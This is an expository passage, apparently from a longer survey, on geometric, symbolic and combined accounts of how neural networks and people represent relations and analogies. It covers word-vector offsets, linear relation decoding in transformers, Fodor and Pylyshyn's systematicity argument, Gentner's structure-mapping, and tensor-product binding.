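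Excluding the question's own words as answers is reasonable in itself, since nobody who understood the question would answer "king". In a real vocabulary, "king" has many neighbours, such as "prince" and "throne", so the offset can help to choose among them. But a high score means little until we know how well a rule without the offset would do.

### Which answers people give, and which they prefer

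Peterson and colleagues made that comparison using people's answers. They collected about 30 responses to each of more than 800 problems, such as "answer is to riddle as key is to ____". They then ranked the whole vocabulary by each of three rules and found the rank of every response. The first was the parallelogram rule. The second ranked words only by their similarity to C. The third, a "nearest-neighbour" rule from the 1990s, ranks words by their closeness to C if A is closer to B than to C, and by their closeness to B otherwise.

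Similarity to C fitted the full spread of answers better than the parallelogram rule did. Where the two rules ranked a response differently, similarity to C ranked it better 53.9 percent of the time with word2vec embeddings and 56.8 percent with GloVe embeddings, which are derived from counts of which words occur near each other. The nearest-neighbour rule beat the parallelogram rule only with GloVe. For the most popular answer to each problem, the parallelogram rule was slightly ahead, but not significantly. These margins are small, but a rule that doesn't use A or B should not have been competitive if people were completing parallelograms.

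People in a hurry may just write down something related to C, so Peterson and colleagues asked other participants to rate how similar the relations in two word pairs were, and compared the ratings with how similar the pairs' offsets were. Agreement varied widely with the kind of relation. It was good for an agent and an instrument (farmer and tractor), but comparing directions failed completely for words of similar meaning and for opposites.

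Peterson and colleagues' last two experiments challenge any account that measures similarity between relations as a distance. A distance is the same in both directions, but people who saw "angry: smile" and then "exhausted: run" rated the relations 4.76 out of 7 for similarity, while people who saw them in the reverse order gave 2.36. Someone who sees "angry: smile" first may reason that anger puts people off smiling, just as exhaustion puts them off running. Seeing "exhausted: run" first may instead suggest that running makes people exhausted, but smiling doesn't make people angry. Order made a significant difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, where chance alone would give about 25. People also accepted "nurse is to patient as mother is to baby" and "mother is to baby as frog is to tadpole" as analogies, but not "nurse is to patient as frog is to tadpole". A mother both cares for a baby and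 is the adult of its kind, and a single offset between two fixed points can't represent both relations. Peterson and colleagues left open whether vectors that change with context, as a transformer's do, might avoid the problem.

Griffiths later returned to the question with Liu and colleagues, who suspected that people might be bad at producing analogies they would recognize as good. They gave six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, 846 of the same problems, 40 times each. They recruited 390 people to rate how similar the two relations were in 4,048 completed analogies, some with human answers and some with the models'.

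Answers from five of the six models earned higher average ratings than people's answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' lead tended to be larger where their answers fitted a parallelogram better than the human ones, as measured with GloVe. An increase of one standard deviation in this difference in fit went with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in the rating gap. Closer similarity to C went with a slightly smaller gap. The models' lead disappeared when the comparison included only the most common answer from each side, because it had come mainly from weak, less common human answers. Even then, the answer that fitted the parallelogram better tended to get the higher rating.

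So the parallelogram rule seems to explain which analogies people approve of better than which they produce, though it explains even their approval only partly. Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms better, using analogies that excluded the word pairs in their test data. The rule's first choice then matched 9.8 percent of human responses, up from 4.8 percent. The correlation between its predictions and people's ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, which still leaves about 94 percent of the variation in ratings unexplained. Similarity to C still did better than the rule on average rank across all answers, although a small number of very bad misses dominate that average.

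Liu and colleagues first measured parallelograms only in GloVe, a separate set of embeddings. They then measured them in the four open models' own activity vectors, and this result matters more for a theory of what networks represent. In those vectors, the parallelogram fit predicted human ratings much less well, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.09, compared with 0.19 for GloVe. Vectors taken while the model was processing the whole analogy predicted the ratings even less well. The models' answers form parallelograms in GloVe, but the study found little evidence that the models produce those answers by adding and subtracting their own vectors.

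### Relations that no single offset can express

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, define a linear analogy as one vector *r* that, when added to the first word's vector in any of the pairs, gives the second word's vector: x + *r* = y. A later section covers their proof of when training on word counts produces such offsets. Simple algebra shows that, under this definition, some relations could not be offsets even in ideal embeddings.

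The word2vec test included the relation between a city and its state. If Dallas + *r* = Texas and Houston + *r* = Texas, then Dallas and Houston must have the same vector. Any many-to-one relation merges its first terms in this way, and a one-to-many relation merges its second terms, so Colin's two aunts in the family tree would have the same vector.

Symmetric relations fit a single direction even less well. If "hot" + *r* = "cold" and "cold" + *r* = "hot", then adding *r* twice returns to the start, so 2*r* = 0. That makes *r* zero and gives both words the same vector. The same goes for "is married to". Cycles have a similar problem. Moving forward one day seven times returns to the same day of the week, so 7*r* = 0 and *r* is again zero.

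In real embeddings, a prediction only needs to land near the right word. Dallas and Houston can have slightly different vectors if both are far from every state but Texas. This tolerance helps little with symmetric relations, where *r* must lead from each word to the other. The two errors must add up to 2*r*, so at least one prediction misses its word by the length of *r* or more. This helps to explain why comparing directions failed for opposites in the ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected. There is no reason for the difference between old and young to point the same way as the difference between happy and sad, and each pair is as good an example in reverse.

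### A matrix for each relation

Multiplying a vector by a matrix can change it in ways that adding a fixed vector cannot. Suppose Dallas is (2, 1) and Houston is (2, 4), where the first number represents the state. A matrix that keeps the first number and replaces the second with zero maps both cities to (2, 0), even though their own vectors differ. A matrix that reverses the sign of the second number maps (3, 2) to (3, −2) and (3, −2) back to (3, 2), so it can represent a symmetric relation. A rotation by one seventh of a circle can represent "the next day of the week".

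Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding*, built a learning method on this idea. Each concept has a vector and each relation has a matrix. For the fact "Colin has father James", multiplying Colin's vector *a* by the relation's matrix *R* should give James's vector *b*. They trained the system to bring *Ra* closer to *b* than to the vectors of other concepts, because minimizing only the distance between *Ra* and *b* would let the system succeed by setting every number to zero. They gradually relaxed the comparison with other concepts as the vectors moved apart.

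One of their tests used the whole numbers from 1 to 50 and nine operations, such as "add 3" and "subtract 1". After training on 143 of the 430 possible facts, the system completed all 430 correctly. It had arranged the numbers in a spiral, so "add 1" was a turn combined with a stretch, not a fixed step. On the family trees, it generally completed all 112 facts (by the paper's count) when 28 of them were withheld from training, a far better result than that of Hinton's 1986 network.

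One-to-many relations are still a problem, because multiplying a matrix by a vector gives only one result. Colin has two aunts, but "aunt" times "Colin" is nearest to just one of them, and forcing the result to equal both would give them the same vector. Paccanaro and Hinton added a stage that turns distances into probabilities, so that several people can each get some. This stage also has a "don't know" option for questions such as who Christopher's father is, since the family tree doesn't go back that far.

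A matrix is more expressive than an offset, but it is harder to infer from examples. One pair of words determines an offset, so the parallelogram rule can work from a single example. In 300 dimensions, the same pair supplies only 300 equations for the matrix's 90,000 unknown numbers, so the system needs many examples of the relation, or some other constraint, before it can complete "A is to B as C is to ____".

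### Linear relations inside transformers

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such matrices in language models that nobody had trained to use them. When a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of France is", many layers of attention and feed-forward blocks lie between the vector for "France" and the prediction. The question was whether a single simple formula could replace them:

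*o* ≈ β*Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the activity vector at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and *o* is the final vector, from which the model predicts the next word. *W* is a matrix, *b* is an added vector and β is a number that scales the first term. To find *W*, a researcher takes a few example subjects and calculates how a slight change in each entry of *s* would change each entry of *o*. These rates of change form a matrix for each subject, and *W* is the average of the matrices. The formula is "faithful" for a new subject if the top word predicted from its output matches the model's.

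For almost half the relations they tried, Hernandez and colleagues found a formula that matched the model's answers for most subjects. For many others, where the answers were mostly names of people or companies, the model answered correctly but they found no good formula. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same variation across relations in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model 87.5 percent of the time for the capitals of countries and 7.5 percent for people's fathers.

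Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, dropped *b* and still got 90 percent faithfulness for relations between forms of a word. The matrix could still be producing an offset, because if all the subject vectors share some constant component, it can turn that component into the same shift for every subject.

Some of the earlier failures may be due to the method, which estimates *W* from only a few examples. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) instead trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences. The probe takes only a model's vector for a sentence and predicts the model's answer to a question about it. When the question was which language the sentence was in, the probe matched Llama 3.1's answers almost perfectly (0.98 out of 1), while the 2023 method failed. With the smaller Gemma 2,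 the probe scored only 0.62. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the older method needed differently worded prompts. These properties also have at most 20 possible answers, whereas the probes in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) had to find the right answer among a whole vocabulary. Their score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, so it would be 1 if the correct answer always came first. At the best layer, it was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for films. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model itself retrieves the facts this way.

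These matrices may not represent relations at all. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's formula to the subjects of every other relation. If each formula captured a distinct relation, it should have failed on the others, but several got more than 70 percent right on a relation they were not made for. For example, a formula for the country of a capital city also works for the country a dish comes from. Christ and colleagues conclude that the formulas pick out broad properties of the subject, such as its country or gender. Some of the overlap is more trivial. A formula for the first letter of a word does well on superlatives because "biggest" and "big" tend to begin with the same token.

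This redundancy made the matrices easy to compress. In GPT-J, 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. A shared structure with fewer than a million numbers did better than matrices fitted one at a time. On a larger set of 79 relations, the compressed version was right for 42 percent of subjects held out from training, compared with 30 percent for always guessing the relation's most common answer.

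Rohweder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They prompted OLMo with each subject followed by "is known for", which mentions no relation, and measured how high the model's own answer to the relation ranked in its output. Across 28 relations, the formula tended to be more faithful when that answer ranked higher, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. By this account, the formula works for capitals because "Paris" is already prominent in the vector for France, and fails for fathers because hardly anyone is known for their father's name.

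They then tested what each part of the formulas contributed. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the capital formula gave the correct capital for 12. When they kept its *b* but took the subject's contribution from the largest-city formula, it still got 12 right. With *b* alone, it got none. The reverse swap cut the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8, and a similar swap between an athlete's sport and playing position made little difference. In these two pairs of relations, then, most of the difference between one relation and the other was in *b*, the added vector, which largely fits the geometric view. But adding *b* gives the right answer only when the model's vector for the subject already contains the relevant facts.

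## The symbolic view: analogy needs explicit structure

On the symbolic view, a system that reasons about relations has to represent them explicitly. For example, it might represent "Colin has father James" as the expression FATHER(Colin, James). Each name is a symbol, and the order of the names shows which person is the father. A program can swap one name for another, or put the whole expression inside a larger one, regardless of what the names stand for. Defenders of this view think analogy depends on operations like these.

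### Keeping a fact

Symbolic and distributed systems differ first in how they store what they know.

| | Symbolic storage | Distributed storage |
|---|---|---|
| Where a fact is | In its own expression, at its own address | In many weights, which also hold other facts |
| Retrieval | Look up the address, or search for expressions that fit a template such as LIKES(?, onions) | Part of a pattern brings back the rest |
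| Adding a fact | Write one more expression | Adjust many weights, usually over many repetitions |
| Deleting a fact | Erase the expression | Adjust the shared weights again |
| Exactness | Returns exactly what was stored | Returns an approximation, which may blend several facts |
| Interference | Writing one expression leaves the others intact | Learning one fact can damage others |
| New items | Needs a rule that covers them | Extends to similar items automatically |

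The onion network shows how much the rows on adding and deleting matter. Suppose it has learned only that chimpanzees like onions, so its ape and chimpanzee weights are both 1/2. Then train it on gibbons alone until it gives them a score of 0. The ape weight falls to 1/4 and the gibbon weight to −1/4, which lowers the chimpanzee's score from 1 to 3/4. Learning the new fact has weakened the old one, although the two are compatible. Training on both facts together restores the chimpanzee's score, but a network that learns this way needs continued training on whatever it should remember.

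Deleting a fact from the network is harder still. After training on both facts, the weights are 1/3 for ape, 2/3 for chimpanzee and −1/3 for gibbon. Setting the gibbon weight to zero doesn't remove the fact about gibbons, because it leaves the gorilla's score at 1/3. The score would be 1/2 if the network had never learned about gibbons. A symbolic program deletes a fact by erasing one line and any conclusions it has drawn from that line.

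Defenders of distributed representation reply that the same sharing lets the network estimate whether gorillas like onions. A symbolic program that stores LIKES(chimpanzee, onions) can't be used to infer anything about gorillas until someone writes a rule for extending facts from one ape to another and decides how far to trust it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distributed storage also copes better with damage than a conventional computer, which usually fails outright when it loses circuitry.

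Neither column describes every system of its kind. Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017), in *Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models*, point out that symbolic programs can use probabilities, run in parallel and learn from data. IBM's Watson, which beat leading human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used more than 900 million grammatical fragments that IBM's software had extracted from text. Language models are also an exception, on the distributed side. They can use a new word or fact as soon as it appears in the prompt, whereas Forbus and colleagues objected that distributed systems could not take in a new term without retraining from scratch. A fact given in the prompt is held in the model's activity, and deleting the sentence removes it cleanly. What the model learned in training is still spread over shared weights.

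### John and the girl

The best-known argument that thought needs explicit structure came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their target was connectionism, the theory that the mind works as a neural network. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".
2. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
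3. Having a thought means being in a state that represents something. Connectionists accept this too.
4. The best explanation of why the two abilities go together is that the two representations consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that each part means about the same in both.
5. Connectionist representations have no such parts. A network can have a node for one of the thoughts and none for the other.
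6. So the mind, at the level where it represents things, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call the property in the first two steps systematicity. They contrast it with learning a language from a huge phrase book. Someone could memorize the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language this way. The argument from systematicity also assumes less than an older argument for mental structure, which relied on people being able in principle to understand infinitely many sentences. Connectionists could deny that, but systematicity requires only pairs of short sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals have it too, so an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle should be able to learn to pick the one with the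 triangle larger than the square.

One of their footnotes criticizes Hinton's proposal for descriptors that combine an identity with a role, such as "John as the one who loves". If that descriptor is a single unit, it is no more closely related to "John as the one loved" than to "has a handle". The family-tree network has this fault. It uses one unit for Colin when he is the person asked about and another when he is the answer, so its design doesn't guarantee that a network that gives James as Colin's father will also give Colin as James's son. Paccanaro and Hinton's later system partly avoids the problem by giving each person a single vector for both roles. A transformer likewise starts with the same embedding for "John" wherever the name occurs.

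Critics have disputed the step from systematicity to symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa, Matthews and Hadley all objected that symbolic systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar whose only rule is "John loves" followed by a noun phrase is symbolic, but it accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn's own derivation assumes a rule that allows any noun phrase in either position, and that rule explains the systematicity. Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, since it would rule out systematicity in every neural network, including the brain and any network built to run a symbolic program.

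Fodor and Pylyshyn can answer Chalmers, because they accept that a network might implement a symbolic system. But the argument is then about how a network is organized, and no longer about whether the mind is a network. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, make the related point that many connectionists had already tried to build structured representations into networks, so structure can't be the main disagreement between the two sides. Tensor products are a well-known later attempt to build in such structure.

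The demand that each part mean the same everywhere is harder to dismiss. The connectionist Paul Smolensky held that the representation of "coffee" should vary with context, so that it differs between coffee in a can and coffee in a person. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "rabbits" and "slower than" mean the same in both premises. A network whose vectors change with context must still keep constant whatever the inference depends on.

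The 2016 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concluded that no network had learned to process complex meanings in a way that extended to a full range of truly new inputs. Language models have since made that conclusion out of date. They can handle both sentences about John and the girl, and can use an invented word as a subject after seeing it only as an object. This nearly meets a strict test proposed by Hadley, but falls short because a transformer splits the invented word into familiar pieces that it has seen in many positions. The models' success refutes the claim that networks can't be systematic, but doesn't settle whether they do it by building representations out of reusable parts. If they do, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that the networks had implemented a symbolic system.

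### Variables

In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues more narrowly that the mind needs rules that apply to variables, and that standard networks can only approximate such rules from large samples. For example, a person who has learned the algebraic rule *x* = *y* + 2 can work out *x* for any *y*, even a number they have never seen, because *y* is a variable. Giving *y* a particular value, such as 5, is called binding, and adding 2 to that value is an operation.

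Copying binary numbers, an example from Marcus's earlier work, shows the difficulty. Suppose a network has four input units and four output units, connected by one layer of weights that start at zero. It is trained to reproduce even numbers such as 0010, 0100 and 0110, which all end in 0. Training changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the input unit it comes from. The last input unit is always 0, so its weights never change, and the trained network returns 1110 when given 1111. A person who had seen the same examples would probably understand the task as copying and answer 1111.

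A network can avoid this failure by using the same weights at every position, as transformers do, so that what it learns about copying one digit applies to all of them. The two attention heads that continue A B C A B with C work for almost any tokens in those places, which looks much like an operation on a variable. Marcus anticipated this kind of answer when he divided networks into those that contain machinery equivalent to operations over variables and those that don't, and argued that only the first group had succeeded in explaining language. If attention heads count as such machinery, the success of transformers supports his claim about variables, even though nobody programmed the symbols in.

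Marcus's forecasts have been less accurate. In 2018, he thought deep learning had no obvious way to take in basic facts such as "dogs have noses" or combine them into complex inferences, and that it was still weak at understanding language. Language models now learn such facts from text and reason with them.

In a 2015 talk, Hinton compared formal symbols to the luminiferous aether, the medium physicists once thought light travelled through. But Marcus, who was in the audience, thought Hinton had suggested a way to map hierarchies of symbols onto vectors. On that reading, symbols would be real causes of the system's behaviour, with vectors as their physical form. Forbus and colleagues instead compared distributed representations to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers added to preserve an Earth-centred model of the heavens.

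### The solar system and the atom

Systematicity and variables concern thought in general. The symbolic theory of analogy comes from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which starts from the observation that a good analogy doesn't require much overall resemblance. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 is more like 2 than like 200, because both depend on the relation "twice as great".

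Gentner represents knowledge as several kinds of expressions. An attribute describes one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as when one fact causes another. Her main example of an analogy is Rutherford's early model of the atom, in which electrons circle a nucleus as planets circle the sun.

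| Known about the solar system | Carried over to the atom |
|---|---|
| YELLOW(sun) | nothing |
| HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) | nothing |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) | MORE MASSIVE THAN(nucleus, electron) |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) |
| REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) | REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus) |
| CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)] | CAUSE[ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus)] |

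The mapping pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. It discards attributes, so nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. It then rewrites the relations with the new names in place of the old ones. (A person may also work in the other direction, using matching relations to decide which objects correspond.)

That leaves the question of why "more massive than" carries over and "hotter than" does not, since both compare the sun with a planet. Gentner's answer is the systematicity principle, which is unrelated to Fodor and Pylyshyn's use of the word: a relation that belongs to a connected system is more likely to carry over than an isolated one. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution constrain one another. If the attraction weakened, the planet would move farther away, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. Two equations summarize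 these links:

- solar system: *F* = *G* × *m*(sun) × *m*(planet) / *R*²
- both systems: *F* = mass × acceleration, for each of the two bodies

In the atom, electric charges replace masses in the first equation, but the lighter body still accelerates more. Temperature appears in neither equation, so the analogy leaves out "hotter than".

The principle depends only on how expressions connect, not on what they are about, and it makes testable predictions. When Gentner asked people to interpret comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", they wrote mostly about relations, although they gave more attributes when describing the objects separately. They also rated comparisons as more apt when they had found more relations in them.

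Gentner thought that spatial models such as Rumelhart and Abrahamson's map of mammals represented attributes well but were extremely limited in expressing relations, especially relations between relations. A step from one animal to another on that map can represent "larger and fiercer than", but nothing on the map can represent one relation causing another. This objection is sound for a three-dimensional map whose points stand for animals, but it doesn't rule out a vector that represents a causal statement.

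A defender of distributed representations can object that the theory assumes part of the answer. Gravity and electrical attraction are different forces, and they match here because the table labels both ATTRACTS. Gentner required relations to be identical to match, because if similar relations could match, their similarity would have to be explained by the similarity of their components, and so on without end. The theory therefore needs a way to establish that two relations are the same before the mapping begins, and overlapping vectors are a natural candidate.

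### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program. Its input is two lists of expressions, one for each situation. It first proposes every local match it can find, without checking whether the matches are compatible. Relations must be identical to match, but quantities such as mass and temperature may match each other if they occupy the same place in matching relations. In the paper's example, the solar system has inequalities of mass and temperature, but the atom has only one of mass. The program therefore proposes matching each of the solar system's inequalities with the atom's.

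The program then combines the local matches into the largest consistent sets. No item may have two partners, and if two expressions match, their parts must match in the same order. The program keeps mass, attraction and revolution together because a single causal statement about the solar system contains all three. The temperature inequality isn't part of any such statement, and it conflicts with mass because both match the same item.

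Next, the program looks for expressions in the solar system that connect to the matched set but are missing from the atom, and copies them across as candidate inferences. Finally, it scores each set. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) explain in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* that a match between two expressions passes some of its score down to the matches between their parts. Matches deep inside a large shared structure therefore get the most support.

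The program found three interpretations. The best, with a score of 6.03, paired the sun with the nucleus and mass with mass. It produced the inference that the difference in mass, together with the attraction, causes the electron to revolve around the nucleus. The second paired the same objects but matched the sun's higher temperature to the nucleus's greater mass, and scored 4.04. The third, which matched the sun's mass to the electron's, scored 1.87.

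This shows that a procedure with no knowledge of physics can select the right analogy by its structure. But the people who wrote the descriptions had already chosen the relevant objects and a common vocabulary, which is arguably the harder part of the problem. Falkenhainer and colleagues recognized that descriptions could be tailored to produce the desired analogy, so they used fixed sets of rules and a standard vocabulary, and also tested descriptions generated by other programs.

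Surface likeness strongly influences what people recall, so the program also had to use it to model memory for stories. Falkenhainer and colleagues used one set of matching rules to simulate people's judgments of how sound a match was, and another set, which left out higher-order relations, to simulate recall.

### Whether people need symbols

Forbus and colleagues built their general argument on this work. They reasoned that analogy and similarity are central to human thought, and that structure-mapping explains both. Since structure-mapping requires relations, including relations between relations, they concluded that human thought requires them too.

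Some of their evidence is hard to explain with a single similarity score. People are quicker to notice that two things differ when the things are very different, but quicker to name a difference when they are very similar. Structure-mapping predicts this, because similar things line up part by part, and the alignment shows where they differ. One program built around the engine did better than most American adults on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning with pictures, and it constructed its own descriptions from drawings. Another learned to transfer physics knowledge from one or two worked examples.

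The last step of the argument is weak because a theory of which parts people match doesn't determine how the brain encodes those parts. A network that matched them in the same way would fit the behavioural evidence equally well. The evidence supports representations that preserve roles and relations, whether or not each role or relation is a separate symbol.

Forbus and colleagues also argued that distributed representations were inadequate in practice, but language models have since weakened two of their objections. The first was about scale. Their symbolic knowledge base had over 118,000 attributes and 23,550 relations between two items, far more than any distributed system of the time could handle. To illustrate the range of comparisons people can make, they cited those of Donald Trump with Mussolini or Berlusconi, which language models now discuss routinely. The second objection was that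 networks processed nested structure by slow sequential scanning, whereas people understand a metaphor within about 1.5 seconds. Transformers process all the positions in a prompt in parallel.

The objection about data has held up better. Forbus and colleagues cite an experiment in which seven-month-old infants learned a grammar-like pattern from 16 examples, each heard three times. An analogy-based program learned it from the same number of examples, but earlier networks needed orders of magnitude more. A language model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, but only after training on trillions of words. Forbus and colleagues quote estimates that a child hears 13 to 45 million words from family by age four. This difference counts against language models as accounts of how people learn, but not against the idea that the activity of a trained model represents relations.

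Forbus and colleagues left open whether people use distributed representations as well as symbols. They had already combined the two in a system that judged whether two sentences mean the same. It used word2vec together with a version of the engine that aligned the sentences' grammatical relations, and it matched the best results then available on a standard test.

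## The combined view: vectors that carry symbolic structure

Some researchers think vectors and symbols are compatible. In their view, activity vectors can record who did what to whom, and a symbolic description may be a coarser account of what those vectors do. Hinton held a version of this view as early as 1986, when he and his colleagues treated distributed patterns as a way to implement symbolic schemes such as semantic networks, which are diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links.

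They added that the symbolic description might capture only a network's coarse features, because a network has abilities that the diagram lacks, such as generalizing automatically and applying many partly fitting rules at once. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network might implement symbols, so the remaining disagreement is about whether a purely symbolic description of such a network leaves out anything important.

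### Reduced descriptions

In the 1986 scheme, the pattern for a type of thing contains the pattern for its broader category, so the chimpanzee pattern includes the ape pattern. If the pattern for a whole also contained the patterns for its parts, as might seem natural, the network could not distinguish being an ape from having an ape as a component. Hinton and colleagues therefore proposed first combining each part with its role to make a new pattern, such as one for "John as agent", and then adding these combined patterns together. The pattern for "John as agent" need not contain the pattern for John, so the network also needs a way to get from each to the other.

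Nested structures cause a further problem. *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks* (Hinton, 1988) gives the example "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary". The clause "John disliked Mary" has nearly as much structure as the whole sentence. If its full pattern must fit inside the pattern for the whole sentence, each level of nesting leaves fewer units for the next.

A conventional computer avoids this by storing an address in place of the thing itself. Hinton considered a symbol to be essentially a small representation that gives "remote access" to a fuller one. An address is usually arbitrary, so a program has to look up the stored item to get any information about it. Hinton wanted compact patterns that already contained some of that information, which he called reduced descriptions. If a computer keeps one type of record in the top half of its memory and another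 type in the bottom half, the first bit of any address indicates the type of record. A reduced description extends this idea to many bits. The network could do most of its work on the compact patterns and expand one into its full form only a few times a second.

Reduced descriptions would help with relations between whole statements, the part of Gentner's theory that seems hardest to implement with vectors. A compact pattern for "the sun attracts the planet" could fill the role of cause in a larger pattern. If similar statements had similar compact patterns, a network could also detect that two causes were alike without reconstructing the full statements.

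### John, Mary and the tensor product

In 1990, Paul Smolensky published an exact method for combining fillers with roles. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, explains why a method of this kind is necessary. If we represent John as (1, 1) and Mary as (1, −1) and leave out the verb, adding the vectors gives (2, 0) for both "John hit Mary" and "Mary hit John", because addition ignores order.

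Smolensky's method gives each role a vector too, here (1, 0) for the agent and (0, 1) for the patient. It multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of its role's vector. The result, called the tensor product, is a matrix with one row per filler entry and one column per role entry. Adding the matrices for the two people gives the matrix for the sentence.

| | First row | Second row |
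|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Mary as patient | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |
| John hit Mary (sum of the two above) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Mary as agent | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| John as patient | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Mary hit John (sum of the two above) | 1, 1 | −1, 1 |

The two sentences now have different matrices. Taking the dot product of each row with the agent vector shows who did the hitting. For "John hit Mary", this gives (1, 1), which is John. The patient vector gives (1, −1), which is Mary. For the other sentence, the results are swapped.

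With these role vectors, the method puts the agent in the left column and the patient in the right, much like the separate groups of units in the 1986 scheme. Roles can also be distributed. If the agent is (0.6, 0.8) and the patient is (0.8, −0.6), the rows for "John hit Mary" become (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). Every number depends on both people, yet the same calculation still returns (1, 1) for the agent and (1, −1) for the patient. When the role vectors aren't at right angles, the calculation needs an adjusted set of vectors, but recovery remains exact unless one role vector is a combination of the others.

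Tensor products also obey the parallelogram rule. Suppose a network represents lists of letters, with each letter's position from the left as its role. Then the vector for V S, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for Q M Z, equals the vector for V M Z. This completes the analogy "Q S is to V S as Q M Z is to V M Z". Here the rule applies to whole structures and holds exactly.

Binding fillers to roles this way makes the representation large. A filler with 1,000 entries and a role with 10 produce a matrix of 10,000 numbers. Using that whole structure as the filler for a role in a larger structure multiplies the size by 10 again. In a variant that multiplies the vectors for the verb, agent and patient together, three vectors of 1,000 entries each produce a billion numbers.

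Compressed variants keep the representation small. Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate proposed in 1991, add up the entries along the matrix's reverse diagonals. In the first example, the matrix for "John hit Mary" shrinks to (1, 2, −1). But an agent of (1, 0) and a patient of (2, −1) would produce the same three numbers, so the compressed vector does not determine who was involved. Holyoak and Hummel (2000) raise this objection to all such schemes in *The Proper Treatment of Symbols in a Connectionist Architecture*. A system that knows every possible filler can choose the one closest to its noisy result, but recovery is no longer exact, and the system will make more mistakes as it packs more into the same vector.

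### Binding by timing

Holyoak and Hummel call their position symbolic connectionism. They accept the argument from systematicity, but they also want distributed patterns, because the bare symbols "dog" and "cat" don't encode what dogs and cats have in common.

An example from Holyoak and Hummel shows why analogy needs binding. Alice loved Sam, Sam loved Betty, and Alice was jealous of Betty. A person who then hears that John loves Mary and Mary loves George can infer that John is jealous of George. The overall similarity of the two stories suggests that somebody is jealous, but not who is jealous of whom. Holyoak and Hummel also describe a 1992 network trained on a million short texts, including stories in which people decided to go somewhere and drove there. Given a story in which George decided to go to the airport, the network typically predicted that he would drive to the restaurant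 or the beach, the destinations in its training stories.

Holyoak and Hummel object that tensor products, which would seem to solve this, change the filler's pattern. The cosine between two bound patterns is the cosine between the fillers times the cosine between the roles. For John as agent and John as patient, that is 1 × 0 = 0, so the two patterns have no similarity by this measure, although both represent John. A worse problem is that binding (−1, −1), the opposite of John, to (−1, 0), the opposite of the agent role, produces exactly the matrix for John as agent.

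Holyoak and Hummel propose binding by timing instead. To represent "John hit Mary", the units for John fire in step with the units for "agent", and the units for Mary fire at other moments, in step with the units for "patient". "Mary hit John" uses the same units with the pairings swapped. Each pairing adds a role pattern to a filler pattern on separate units. If the role and filler patterns have equal length, John as agent and John as patient have a cosine of 1/2, because the half that represents John is identical. Synchrony lasts only while the units are firing, so long-term memory still requires the kind of combined patterns that Holyoak and Hummel criticize.

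There is some evidence of synchronized firing in the visual and frontal cortex, but this doesn't establish that the brain uses timing to bind roles. The objection to tensor products also depends on how the rest of the system reads them. It will fail to detect that both patterns contain John if it compares them whole, but if it first extracts the filler, as in the calculation above, it gets the same vector for John each time.

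### Whether concepts are vectors

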